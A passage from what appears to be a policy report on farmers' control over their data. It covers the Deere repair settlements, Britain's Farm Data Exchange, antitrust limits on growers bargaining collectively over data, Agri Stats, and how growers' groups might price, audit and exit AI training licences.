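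The regulators did add supervision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to report on its compliance every 60 days until it has released all the tools, and every year for ten years. Deere must also open the relevant records to inspectors on five days' notice, and the regulators can ask the court to hold it in contempt. Dealers may not retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs, but the order gives farmers no right to sue under it.

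### What the settlements give farmers in data

| Data or power | What farmers get |
|---|---|
| Fault codes | They can read and clear them |
| Live and stored machine readings | They can view them |
| The machine's location | They can view it on a map |
| Machine Health Insights, Deere's information on a machine's condition | Near real-time access, due by 31 December 2026 |
| Yield maps, planting and spraying records | Nothing new |
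| Limits on Deere's own use of records, including for AI training | None |

The order gives farmers oversight of their machines and some control, since Deere may require an independent mechanic to have the owner's consent before using the tools on a machine. It gives them almost no control over the records that train agronomic models. The order lets farmers view machine readings but, unlike the EU's Data Act, does not make Deere send a copy to a rival software company.

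Farmers also exercise these rights through Deere's own platform, mainly with PRO Service, an addition to Operations Center. In 2025 it cost $195 a year for each machine linked to the farmer's account, according to Farm Policy News' *John Deere Gets Access to Competitor Data in FTC Case* (2025). A farmer with six machines would pay $1,170 a year and have all six connected to Deere, which already collects the data. Deere must offer offline diagnostics and reprogramming by the end of 2026, which should reduce that dependence. Few farmers have taken up PRO Service so far. Tsai quotes a September report in Wired that about a thousand people were using it each day, a year after its launch.

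Rob Larew, president of the National Farmers Union, credited the regulators' settlement to farmers who had "refused to stay quiet", according to Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026). Farmers probably deserve much of the credit, since they sued almost three years before the regulators did. Larew still wants a national repair law. The settlements bind one manufacturer for ten years and do nothing for farmers with other makes of tractor.

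### Where the Deere cases stood in December 2026

The farmers' settlement has preliminary approval, and the judge will decide at a hearing on 19 January 2027 whether it is fair. Customers had until 4 December to opt out or object and have until 31 December to file a claim. Those who opt out or do nothing get no money, but only those who opt out can still sue over the same conduct. Both groups keep the access to tools, according to *Farmers have until Dec. 31 to file claims in Deere settlement* (Koons, 2026).

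One repair advocate urged farmers to opt out because the payments were so small, according to *Deadline approaching for eligible farmers to opt out* (Johnson, 2026). Willie Cade of the Repair Association, a campaign group, told Koons that most farmers know what they paid for repairs but not how many hours of labour the bills covered. They also don't know how many others will share the fund, so they must decide whether to opt out without knowing how much they would receive.

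Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who had been a lead plaintiff, turned against the deal. He says he checked the repair records behind the claims for his own farm and 12 others, and found missing invoices, duplicates and repairs dated after the farmer had sold the machine. The farmers' payments depend on these records, which they did not compile and are struggling to correct. Wilson asked the court for at least 90 more days, and it scheduled a hearing for 4 December, also the deadline to object, according to Martin (2026), in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines*.

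The regulators' order becomes legally binding when the judge signs it. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime, so farmers don't have to wait for the signature to get the tools.

### Britain's Farm Data Exchange

The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), a British public body that farmers fund through a compulsory levy, wants to build a Farm Data Exchange so that farmers don't have to enter the same figures into multiple forms. The project began with environmental data. AHDB (2025) commissioned a trial that would take cattle movements, processors' figures and feed records from existing databases and pass them to a commercial carbon calculator, which estimates a farm's greenhouse gas emissions. Fifteen farmers were to help design and test the page where users grant permissions, according to FarmingUK's *AHDB launches farmer-led data solution to ease red tape*.

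In April 2026, AHDB declared the trial a success and said farmers would keep "full control" over who saw their data and how it was used (AHDB, 2026). Adam Short, who runs AHDB's data programmes, said in DairyNews.today's *Farm Data Exchange Pilot Seeks to Enhance Dairy Data Management* that AHDB would not hold the data. Sophie Gregory, an organic dairy farmer in Dorset who took part in the trial, said in Farmers Weekly's *AHDB Farm Data Exchange given the green light* that the exchange would save her a huge amount of time.

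The exchange reminded other farmers of the Greener Farms Commitment, an optional environmental module that Red Tractor, a farm assurance scheme whose logo appears on supermarket food, announced in 2023. Farmers had feared that supermarkets would soon refuse to buy from anyone without it, and they were furious that Red Tractor had developed it with retailers and hardly consulted farmers. Red Tractor eventually dropped it. By August 2026 farmers feared that buyers would similarly use the exchange to demand environmental data. AHDB replied that the exchange would be voluntary and under farmers' control (Kay, 2026, *AHDB defends Farm Data Exchange against GFC comparisons*).

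Even if AHDB keeps that promise, the farmers can still be right. Suppose five dairy farms have carbon footprints of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 kilograms per litre of milk, and a buyer pays more for lower figures. If nobody shares data, the buyer assumes that each farm is at the average, 1.1, so the two best farms gain by sharing. The buyer then assumes that the other three are at their average, 1.2, so the farm at 1.1 shares as well. The last two average 1.25, so the farm at 1.2 shares, and the buyer can guess the fifth farm's figure. In this process, which economists call unravelling, each farm chooses freely but none has any privacy left by the end.

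It depends on a buyer who rewards low figures and draws conclusions when a farmer shares none. AHDB describes a similar incentive in its own case for the exchange, suggesting that farmers who prove they meet environmental standards might get better loans or cheaper insurance. Lenders who give a discount for proof are in effect charging more to farmers who keep their records private. A permissions page can't protect farmers from that. A rule forbidding buyers and lenders to demand the data would protect them better, but AHDB has no power over supermarkets or banks. Supporters can fairly reply that buyers already ask for this information, and that farmers are better off providing it once through a body they fund than filling in a separate form for each buyer.

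British farmers have more leverage over AHDB than FieldView's customers had over Bayer. The exchange has no data to pass on without their consent, and in a survey of 480 farmers described on AHDB's *Farm Data Exchange (FDE)* page, only about half were likely to use it. Farmers can also threaten to end the levies they pay AHDB. In 2021 potato and horticulture growers voted to end theirs, and the government abolished both. AHDB has started to listen, and the official minutes in *Summary of EWG meeting 23 February 2026* (2026) list clearer controls over data use among farmers' requests to the project. AHDB began writing a business plan in April, but the exchange was still a proposal in August.

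AHDB's promise about how others use the data would cover AI training if taken literally. However, as with the Dutch and Belgian permission services, a farmer could stop further deliveries of records but might never learn that a recipient had trained a model on records already delivered.

### Would the same pressure work over AI training?

The Tillable protest began with letters, which farmers could show to each other as they asked how the company had come up with the price. The use of their records that they were protesting had probably never happened. When a platform trains a model on yield maps, farmers receive no letter and see no change in their accounts, except perhaps better recommendations, so the platform can train on the same records for years without a complaint.

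Publicity can have the same effect as the letter. In August 2023, users of Zoom, the video-meeting service, noticed wording in its terms that seemed to let the company train AI on their calls. After a few days of outcry, Zoom rewrote the terms to say that it would not. This is good evidence that protest over AI training can work, but Zoom's users had new wording to point to and several other services to switch to. A farmer who accepted a broad research clause in 2019 has no new wording to notice, and a rival platform may have the same clause.

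Farmers would also have to object in time. Climate cancelled Tillable's connection to FieldView while it was still only a plan, and the British exchange is still at that stage. But AI developers tend to announce a model after they have trained it, as Carbon Robotics did with its weed-recognition model, and by then an objection can affect only later versions.

How much a company will concede depends on what the dispute could cost it. A platform that earns $100 million a year from subscriptions, and expects a bad week online to lose it 3 percent of them, would drop any plan worth less than $3 million a year. It could easily give up a rental partnership that nobody has built yet, but it wouldn't give up the model that its whole service runs on. Protesters would do better to oppose a particular deal, such as a plan to license the model to a seed company or a land investor. That would be much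 more like the Tillable affair, with a named partner and a contract that the platform could still refuse to sign.

Lawyers would have a harder case over AI training than they had over repairs. Deere's customers had invoices from dealers and could argue that each was too high. A farmer whose yield map helped to train a model has no invoice, and has usually signed a contract that allows this use. If a company went beyond its contract, the farmer would have a claim but would first have to discover the breach. In the regulators' case, Deere had to hand over dealer scorecards and the prices of individual parts and repairs. A court could likewise make a platform produce its training records, but only if the plaintiffs already had enough evidence to start a case.

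Courts are also slow. The farmers sued Deere in 2022 and will not have a final ruling before 2027. A platform that retrains its yield model after each harvest would produce at least four new versions in that time.

The regulators' order against Deere offers a better pattern than the farmers' lawsuit because it covers tools that do not exist yet. Once more than half of Deere's American dealer locations have a new repair tool, Deere must offer it to farmers, and it must justify to the regulators any tool it holds back. An order on AI training could similarly require a company to report each new model and the records used to train it, and inspectors could compare those records with the permissions farmers had given. None of the voluntary codes lets an outsider make that check inside a company's systems. But regulators could get such an order only if the training broke a law. Nebraska's new Act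 permits such training, so the state's attorney general would have very little to sue over.

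## Whether growers may lawfully bargain together over data

If farmers jointly withhold their records until a company pays more, the company could use competition law against them, as farmers did against Deere. American and European farmers have exemptions that let them bargain together over what they grow. Nobody has tested whether the American exemption covers data, and the European one almost certainly does not.

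### Why a joint price is usually illegal

Under the Sherman Act of 1890, competitors in the United States may not agree to restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement among rivals to fix a price, or to boycott a buyer until it pays more, as illegal in itself. Prosecutors don't have to show that the agreement did any damage, and the rivals can't defend it by showing that the price was reasonable. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured buyers can sue for three times their losses.

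The rule protects buyers, but binds weak sellers as well as strong ones. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at rates the city set, refused new cases until the city paid more. The city gave in within about two weeks. In 1990 the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal, even though the city was the only buyer and the old rates were very low. Without an exemption, ten thousand farmers who agreed to license their yield maps for no less than $2 an acre would be in much the same position.

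The antitrust rule does not apply to unions because their members are employees. Farmers run independent businesses, so they needed their own exemption. Section 6 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, covered mutual-help farm organisations without capital stock, but it did not specify what a cooperative could do, according to the National Council of Farmer Cooperatives. Congress passed the Capper-Volstead Act in 1922 to cover cooperatives with capital stock and to specify what cooperatives could do. It wanted to even up the bargaining between many farmers, each selling a small amount of an identical product, and a few large buyers.

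### The Capper-Volstead Act

The Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Authorization of associations; powers* (2024), lets farmers act together in "processing, preparing for market, handling, and marketing" the agricultural products they produce, so they can agree on a price. Their association must work for its members' mutual benefit as producers. It must also either give each member one vote, regardless of capital owned, or pay dividends of no more than 8 percent a year on capital. It may not handle more produce, by value, from non-members than from members.

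If an association monopolises trade so much that prices rise unduly, the agriculture secretary can order it to stop. USDA's *Antitrust Status of Farmer Cooperatives* adds that farmers may not join with non-producers in anticompetitive conduct. The government can also sue a group that includes a cooperative. In June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and 17 states sued three egg producers, one of which includes a cooperative, accusing them of manipulating egg prices together.

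### How potato growers bargain with a processor

A bargaining association negotiates for growers but need not own, store or sell any of the crop. The Southern Idaho Potato Cooperative (SIPCO) has done this with the three companies that buy most of the region's processing potatoes, which become frozen chips. A typical round goes like this:

1. Growers join and authorise the association to negotiate for them.
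2. Before planting, its negotiators compare growers' costs and meet each processor.
3. They agree a master contract with a price and adjustments for variety and quality.
4. Members vote on it.
5. Each grower signs an individual contract with the processor, delivers the potatoes and receives the payment.

The 2014 contract with McCain paid $7.60 to $7.80 per hundredweight (45 kilograms) for Russet Burbanks, according to PotatoPro's *Southern Idaho Potato Cooperative*, a trade news report. SIPCO also gave McCain price protection, which normally entitles the first buyer that signs to any lower price its rivals get later. Without that protection, no processor would want to settle first.

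In 2015, potato processors were cutting back after a labour slowdown at West Coast ports. Idaho growers accepted prices 1 percent lower from Lamb Weston and 1.5 percent lower from McCain and Simplot, and the processors promised each farm at least 90 percent of its 2014 acreage (PotatoPro's *Idaho potato growers accept slight price cut in processing contracts* (2015)). At $7.70 a hundredweight and an assumed yield of 400 hundredweight an acre, the 1.5 percent cut cost growers $46 an acre, while losing a contract would have cost them $3,080 an acre in sales. The trade was sensible, and a grower bargaining alone would have had little chance of getting it.

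### A buyer's right to refuse

The *Agricultural Fair Practices Act of 1967* (1968) protects growers' associations from retaliation by "handlers", the companies that buy, process or contract for farm products. A handler may not refuse to deal with a grower or offer worse terms because the grower belongs to an association, and may not pay growers to leave one. Injured growers can sue for damages within two years. But under section 5, nothing in the Act shall "require a handler to deal with an association of producers".

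A processor can therefore go around the association, provided it doesn't punish members. In 2010, after a dispute with ConAgra had ended joint talks, Idaho growers contracted on their own, according to PotatoPro. In 2017 McCain went straight to farms and told growers how much it wanted, but gave the price only to those who signed a non-disclosure agreement, SIPCO's director told the Idaho Falls Post-Register (2017). Talks with the other two processors, which had been going well, then stalled. The secrecy matters as much as going around the association, because growers who can't compare offers can't tell whether holding out is worth it.

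Potato growers in Tasmania had a similar experience this year in a dispute with Simplot over prices and its plan to put 30,000 fewer tonnes through its Ulverstone plant (PotatoPro's *Simplot and Tasmanian Potato Growers Remain at Odds Over French Fry Contracts* (2026)). Simplot warned growers that if they didn't sign by 5pm on 15 September, it would give their volume to others. Most signed at 4.45pm, for an average price cut of 2.5 percent, according to the farm lobby TasFarmers in PotatoPro's *Tasmanian Potato Growers Sign Simplot Contracts With Average 2.5 Percent Price Cut* (2026). One large grower gave up potatoes instead. The factory needed the growers' crop, but the AUD 1.8 billion they had invested in growing it probably weakened their bargaining position, since most of that investment would earn much less without Simplot.

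Twelve American states had laws on farm bargaining when Lang reviewed them in a thesis. Michigan's went furthest. The state could accredit an association as the exclusive agent for all producers of a crop if its members made up more than half of those producers and grew more than half of the crop. Even producers who had not joined then had to pay it a fee and keep to its contracts. This addressed free riding and stopped processors from making separate deals with individual growers.

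Two asparagus farms and a processors' association sued, with the federal government's support. In 1984, in *Michigan Canners*, a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court struck down the fee and the compulsory contracts. The 1967 Act defines "handler" broadly enough to include growers' own associations, so these associations, like processors, may not coerce growers. Congress wanted growers to choose freely, and Michigan had authorised what federal law forbade. States can still encourage bargaining, and Maine requires processors to negotiate in good faith with qualified associations. But no state can make an association's contract binding on farmers who don't want it, which rules out the strongest remedy for free riding.

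### Is a yield map an agricultural product?

A data cooperative that relied on the Capper-Volstead Act would have to argue that data is a product of farming, that this makes it an "agricultural product", and that licensing it is marketing.

In a 1974 case about potato growers, a federal appeals court held that an association that only bargains over price is marketing its members' crop. The court relied on a dictionary definition of marketing that included supplying market information. Cleaning yield readings and putting them into one format could also count as preparing them for market.

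The first two steps are harder. The Act does not define "agricultural products". A cooperative could point to a 1946 marketing statute that defines them to include all products "raised or produced on farms", and argue that a combine produces a yield map in the same pass as the grain. Congress also wrote the Act for dispersed farmers facing a few large buyers, a situation that closely resembles the market for farm data.

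A company would reply that legislators in 1922 had wheat and milk in mind, and that a statute about moving products through "interstate and foreign commerce" concerns goods. The 1946 definition also comes from a different law with a different purpose. Courts read the exemption narrowly, according to *The Capper-Volstead Act and Defenses*, and a cooperative must show its activities fit within it. The company's reading is more likely to win, though the other is reasonable.

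Even if the exemption covered data, many data cooperatives might not qualify, because every member must be a farmer. The Supreme Court denied the exemption to the citrus cooperative Sunkist in 1967 because some members were packing houses that grew no fruit. In 1978 the Court denied it to a chicken marketing group because some members owned no farms and contracted out the raising of their birds. The owners of GiSC, the Texas data cooperative, came to include cotton gins and supply cooperatives, which would have exposed it to the same challenge. Nebraska's new law counts landlords and equipment owners as producers of farm data, but a landlord who only collects rent is unlikely to be a farmer under the federal Act.

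Farmers can probably agree to hold a harvested crop off the market while they negotiate. But in a case against the United Potato Growers of America, an Idaho trial court held that the antitrust exemption does not cover joint limits on planting, according to Labaton's *I Can't Make You Love Me If You Won't*. The exemption may therefore cover a data strike in which growers refuse to license existing data, such as last year's yield maps, but not one in which they agree to switch off their yield monitors, which is closer to agreeing not to plant.

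Farmers usually trade their data for software, so they are buying as well as selling. Joint purchases of farm supplies fall outside the exemption, though plaintiffs have rarely challenged them, according to *Antitrust and Agriculture*. If a group bargained over the price of a FieldView subscription, ordinary antitrust law would apply to that part of the deal.

No court or agency appears to have ruled on any of this. A cooperative could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue over a planned arrangement. It could also defend the arrangement without relying on the antitrust exemption. When competitors create something none of them could sell alone, courts are more lenient and weigh the benefits against the harm. A cooperative that cleaned, combined and sold 10,000 farms' records as one dataset would have a good case, but farmers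 who only agreed on a minimum price and kept dealing separately would have a very weak one.

The 1967 Act bans retaliation against members of any farmers-only organisation that promotes farmers' common interest, so a data cooperative could qualify even if data is not an agricultural product. But the ban applies only to handlers. These include a seed company that contracts with farmers to grow its seed, but probably not a pure software company that closed the accounts of a data union's members.

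### Agri Stats and the danger of pooled data

Pooling data can also help companies act against farmers and consumers. Agri Stats, an Indiana firm founded in 1985, collected price, cost and output figures directly from meat processors' accounting systems, standardised them and sent them back as reports that ranked each company against its rivals. The United States sued the firm in September 2023, and six states joined the suit.

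Under Agri Stats' "give-to-get" rule, a processor had to supply complete data on all its plants to receive the reports. Processors could see what their competitors paid the farmers who raised their birds, but Agri Stats refused to give those figures to farmers, according to the complaint in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026). A grower therefore had to negotiate without knowing the going rate, which the chicken company knew.

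Under the government's theory, Agri Stats's reports could keep prices high without any secret meeting among processors. A processor that ranked fifth out of six on price for boneless chicken breast knew that customers had few cheaper suppliers, so it could safely charge more. A processor considering a price cut knew that its rivals would soon see it and could match it. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) reports that the government's economist, Marc Rysman, found processors nearly twice as likely to raise a price the reports marked as low as to lower one marked as high. In a competitive market, the two should happen at about the same rate. Rysman also estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent after Agri Stats suspended its reports on those meats during private lawsuits. These figures come from one side's expert,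 and Agri Stats never had to answer them in court because the case settled before trial, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for the pattern.

The settlement of 7 May 2026 bans the sales reports and requires that:

- data in the remaining reports is at least 45 days old on average;
- reports give industry or quartile averages, with almost no figures for single companies or plants;
- anyone in the country can buy most of the reports, on terms no worse than small processors get, without contributing data;
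- a monitor checks compliance for seven years.

Agri Stats has had to comply with the settlement since 18 May, when the judge signed an interim order. Final approval depends on a public comment period and a finding that the settlement is in the public interest. In *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, the American Economic Liberties Project objected that the government settled just after the judge had refused to dismiss the case and days before the trial.

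Some farm data services, such as FBN's seed database, have a similar rule. The differences matter more, however:

| | Agri Stats | A pool of maize growers' records |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | A few dozen processors, with over 90 percent of broiler chicken sales | Thousands of farms, none able to move the price |
| Detail | Named companies and plants | Averages, if the pool aggregates properly |
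| Age | Weekly reports on the previous week | Usually one or more seasons |
| Who sees the results | Processors only | Whoever the pool's rules admit |

Maize growers can hardly raise the price of maize by comparing yields, but a small group that grows most of a speciality crop might raise its price, especially if the group shared planting plans. The companies that receive the data pose a greater risk to competition. If four seed companies subscribed to a model trained on what farmers in each county paid and harvested, each could work out how much farmers there would be willing to pay and expect its rivals to do the same. The Justice Department's proposed 2025 settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, addresses a similar problem by barring the company from training its models on landlords' private data less than 12 months old. A data cooperative could put the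 same kinds of limits in its licences to protect its own members from higher prices.

### Producer organisations in the European Union

European law is more generous to farmers than American law but defines more clearly which products it covers. National governments can recognise producer organisations that farmers set up and control. Since 2018, recognised organisations in any farm sector have been able to plan members' production and negotiate prices for them, provided they carry out a real joint activity, such as storage or transport, and place members' output on the market. Dairy farmers have separate rules, under which one organisation may negotiate for at most 4 percent of the EU's milk and a third of a country's. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that cartel law applied to French endive organisations that coordinated prices with one another. American associations, by contrast,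 may share a marketing agency.

Data is not on the EU treaties' list of agricultural products. A group of Dutch potato growers could therefore agree on a price for their potatoes, but they could set a joint price for their growing records only if ordinary competition law allowed it. The Data Governance Act does not exempt data cooperatives from the cartel rules.

### Writers, programmers and others without an exemption

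Most people whose work trains AI models have less protection than farmers. Hollywood screenwriters can strike over AI because they are employees with a union. American law treats novelists, freelance journalists and independent programmers as businesses, so an agreement among them to refuse all AI licences below a set price could be as illegal as the Washington lawyers' boycott. They can refuse individually, sue together over copyright, or license through collective bodies that courts have accepted.

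Treating data as labour may help some data suppliers bargain together. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could jointly refuse to race in order to get better pay, even though they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about pay for their labour and not the price of a product. Programmers paid by the task to write training examples could make the same argument. It fits farmers less well, because a farmer who licenses a yield map is selling a product, as is a novelist who licenses a finished book.

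The European Commission made a similar distinction in its 2022 guidelines, which allow self-employed people without staff to bargain collectively with larger clients over their working conditions. The guidelines do not cover people who only earn money from assets they own, though the Commission said it would not act against certain collective agreements that authors make under the EU's copyright directive.

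### Proposed reforms

Congress could settle whether growers may bargain together over data by adding data to the Capper-Volstead Act and the Agricultural Fair Practices Act of 1967. Two bills that would have let other groups bargain jointly did not pass. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act covered news publishers negotiating with large online platforms, and the Protect Working Musicians Act of 2023 covered independent musicians negotiating with streaming services and AI developers. Vincent, Prewitt and Li's proposal for collective bargaining over information is broader, since it would need legal protection for joint ventures in any field. The legal position of such ventures became less certain in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

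Australia has a simpler model. Since 2021, businesses and independent contractors with a turnover below AUD 10 million have been able to bargain as a group after filing a brief notice. The exemption isn't limited to farm products, so it could cover yield maps, novels or code. It does not permit a joint boycott, which would be the group's main threat, and the other side can decline to negotiate.

Opponents of wider exemptions worry that large rights holders would use them too. A few publishers that hold most of the back catalogue could set a price that only the biggest AI developers could afford. The turnover limit addresses much of this concern.

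A duty to bargain would change more. A bill from the early 1970s would have required processors to negotiate in good faith with qualified farm associations. It would also have barred them from dealing with others during the talks or giving others better terms afterwards, which would have prevented a move like McCain's in 2017. Neither that bill nor a 1999 bill on good-faith bargaining (GovInfo's *Agricultural Fair Practices Act*) became law.

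Canada created a duty of this kind in 2023, when it passed a law to make large platforms pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay CAD 100 million a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. An AI developer under a similar duty would face the same choice, and would probably do without any farm records it could replace with satellite images or its own trials.

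## Negotiating a training licence with an AI developer

A training licence is a contract that sets the terms under which a developer may train AI models on someone else's data. Farmers who join a platform often grant one without noticing, but none of the farm groups described so far has published a licence that it negotiated with a developer. Deals made by songwriters, publishers and archives show what a growers' group could ask for, and how much depends on copyright, which farmers seldom hold.

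### Deals in music, publishing and archives

STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, signed its first AI licence in 2025. The licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*. STIM charges for training and again for the songs the model generates. It divides the training money equally among the licensed works, and the output money using software from Sureel that estimates which works influenced each new song. Where the estimate is unreliable, STIM divides the output money according to how the service used the works in training. It has not disclosed the revenue shares, and a developer needs a new licence for each version of its model, according to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models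 on copyrighted music*.

Few songwriters are in the licence yet. STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included* explains that the participants own both their songs and the recordings, and that anyone else would need consent from the recording's owner and every co-writer. A growers' group would have the same problem on rented land, where the landlord and the contractor may also have claims to the data. In May 2026, STIM's members voted to create a separate category of rights for AI, which the board had proposed to give them choice and control (STIM (2026)).

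GEMA, the German music rights society, published its asking price in 2024. It wants 30 percent of a music generator's net income, a minimum royalty that rises with the amount of output, and a share of what others later earn from the generated music, according to GEMA's *Two components*. It has sued two developers of generative AI, OpenAI and Suno. In July 2026 it also launched a training dataset of about 178,000 sound files, including the rights to both songs and recordings. GEMA offers the dataset only to makers of tools whose output does not compete with the music they trained on. The first customer, Klangio, turns recordings into sheet music, so it poses little threat to GEMA's members, unlike the developers GEMA has sued. GEMA has not announced a price for the dataset.

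In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) worked with two bodies that represent over 4,500 publishers and 125,000 writers to develop an AI training licence for text. CLA designed it especially for those who cannot negotiate their own deals. Developers can use it for large-scale training or for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on specialised material), and CLA promises to cover them if someone else sues for infringement (CLA's *AI training licensing for businesses*). The agency quotes terms on request and does not name any customers.

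READ-COOP, a European cooperative based in Innsbruck, avoided such negotiations by becoming the developer. Archives, universities and individual researchers own it, and it runs Transkribus, a service that turns images of old handwriting into text. An archive can transcribe a few dozen pages by hand and train a model on them, and the model stays private unless the archive shares it. Members receive no fee for their transcriptions, but they get a better tool and a say in how the cooperative runs it, and the surplus goes back into the software. EU research grants had paid for much of the development before the cooperative took over in 2019, so READ-COOP, like the dairy database, started with a working product.

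### What a legal claim adds

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A federal judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

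That sum reflects legal risk and has little to do with what one book adds to a model. American copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement without proving any loss, and the case covered nearly half a million works, so Anthropic was settling a risk that could in theory have exceeded $70 billion. Ordinary deals pay much less. Haynes (2025), in *AI Licensing*, a guide written for the non-profit agricultural publisher CABI, puts the middle of the range for an academic monograph at $550 and the bottom at $100. He thinks the settlement might raise prices, but he reports that AI companies have been buying printed books in bulk and scanning them, which avoids the need for a licence.

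GEMA's case against Suno shows a second benefit. GEMA asked the Munich court for an injunction, disclosure and damages, and in July 2026 the court largely upheld its claims, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* reports that the judgment covers training in the United States as well as copying in Europe. OpenAI has appealed against GEMA's earlier victory over it, so the law is not settled.

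Yield readings have no copyright, so farmers can't threaten an AI developer with a copyright claim over them. A farmer whose platform trained a model in breach of contract would normally have to prove a loss, and the loss from having one field added to a training set is close to zero. A growers' group can partly make up for this by writing fixed damages into the licence, say $500 per farm for each unlicensed model, which would come to $2.5 million a model for 5,000 farms. American courts will generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of harm that is hard to measure.

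### What the developer may build, and for how long

Suppose 5,000 maize growers, averaging 1,000 acres each, form a group that holds ten seasons of cleaned planting, spraying and harvest records, and that antitrust law allows the group to license the records as a single dataset. The group and the developer should first agree on which models the developer may train.

The clause should name one model and one purpose, such as recommending seeding and nitrogen rates for maize, and require a new agreement for each new version, as STIM does. It should forbid using the records to set seed prices for individual farms, bid for land that members rent, or decide who gets a loan. GEMA's bar on competing tools is a useful precedent. The clause should also cover models trained on the licensed model's output. Otherwise, the developer could use the licensed model to generate synthetic records and train an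 unlicensed successor on them.

Duration is harder to negotiate, because a developer cannot remove a document from a model that has been trained on it. Haynes says publishers treat a licence to train a general model as perpetual and often price it as 15 years of use. For a factsheet sold to the largest commercial buyers, he suggests $150 for permanent training rights and $10 for a year of retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up the document when it answers a question and the developer can remove it when the year ends. Haynes's sample terms for a three-year licence let developers keep content they have already built into their products after the licence ends.

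A growers' group should limit the use of the model trained on its records as well as the use of the records themselves. For example, the licence might give the developer three seasons to train the model and one more to sell recommendations from the last version. After that, the developer would have to renew the licence, retrain the model without the group's records, or keep paying.

### A price for 5,000 farms

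The earlier invented curve, in which a model trained on data from n farms is worth $100 million × n / (n + 2,000), gives a ceiling for the price. If that value covers a three-season licence, the ceiling depends heavily on how much farm data the buyer already has.

| The developer already has | Added value over three seasons | Most it would pay per acre per year | Each farm's yearly payment if the two sides split the gain |
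|---|---|---|---|
| Records from 5,000 other farms | $11.9 million | $0.79 | $397 |
| Satellite and trial data equal to 2,000 farms | $27.8 million | $1.85 | $926 |
| No farm data | $71.4 million | $4.76 | $2,381 |

The $2 an acre that Farmobile once guaranteed would be too much for the first two buyers. If cleaning and storing the records costs the group $1.5 million a year, or $300 a farm, a deal with the first buyer leaves each member $97. The data would be worth far more to the third buyer, but a company with no data of its own is likely to be a start-up with little cash. Real prices would also be lower because the curve attributes a model's whole value to its data.

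The developer could pay the group in several ways. A fee per acre is predictable, and anyone can check the acreage, but members gain nothing extra if the model succeeds. A fee per recommendation rises with sales and requires a reliable count of recommendations. A share of revenue at GEMA's asking rate of 30 percent would bring $6 million a year from a product that earned $20 million net, or $1,200 a farm. But a seed company might give the recommendations away to sell more seed, leaving no revenue to share, so the group would also need a minimum payment. At 50 cents an acre, that would be $2.5 million a year.

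Free use of the finished model might be worth more to members than cash. If a subscription costs $1 an acre, the average member saves $1,000 a year, which is more than the cash payment from either of the first two buyers. Serving one more farm costs the developer very little, so it would object only if it had hoped to sell to the members and would be giving up as much as $5 million a year. The dairy industry's fee credits work the same way, with much smaller sums.

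The group has to decide for itself how to divide the money. It could pay every farm the same, as STIM pays the same amount for every work used in training, or it could pay by the acre. It might pay extra for complete records.

### Reports, audits, resale and exit

The developer should report every training run, including its date, the model version and the files used. The group can give each file a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. An auditor can then compare the hashes in the developer's training logs with those of the licensed files. This catches careless breaches, but not a developer that keeps a second copy and trains on it without logging the run.

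The group could also check for copying by adding a few invented farm fields to its records, as mapmakers used to draw streets that did not exist. The buyer would agree to this in advance without knowing which fields were false. If a model the group had never licensed reproduced the invented results for those fields, the group would have evidence of copying. The method is uncertain for yield models, because a well-built model smooths out odd records.

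The licence should forbid the developer from passing on the records and require it to get the group's consent before licensing the model to anyone else. The 2025 US model agreement includes only the ban on passing on records. The licence should treat a sale or bankruptcy of the developer as a transfer. The group should also check its own brokers. Haynes warns that firms that package publishers' content for AI developers take part of the revenue and often keep the right to use the content in their own AI.

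The exit clause has to cover departures by single farmers and by the whole group. A farmer who leaves the group can reasonably expect the developer to omit that farm's records from the next training run. If the whole group leaves, it will want the developer to withdraw or retrain the model, though that depends on what is technically possible.

### Why it is hard to take data out of a model

A farm's data is easy to remove from the simplest models. A linear regression predicts yield by multiplying each condition in a field by a weight and adding up the results. The software finds the weights, w, by solving A·w = b, where A and b are sums over all the rows in the training table. To remove a farm, the company subtracts that farm's contribution from both sums and solves again. The result is exactly the model the company would have built without that farm's data.

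Training a neural network makes many thousands of small adjustments to its internal numbers, and each adjustment starts from where the previous one ended. Using one farm's records changes every later adjustment, so the developer cannot remove their influence by deleting one part of the model.

Retraining without the records is still the only way to be certain that their influence is gone. This is quite practical for a yield model, since companies retrain after harvest anyway and computing probably costs little compared with cleaning the data. For a large general-purpose model, retraining can cost tens of millions of dollars or more. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a cheaper arrangement, in which the developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. Deleting a record then means retraining only the model for the part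 that contained it. A growers' group could ask the developer to keep its records in separate parts, so that if the group left, the developer could switch off the models trained on them. Splitting the data reduces accuracy, because each model learns from less of it.

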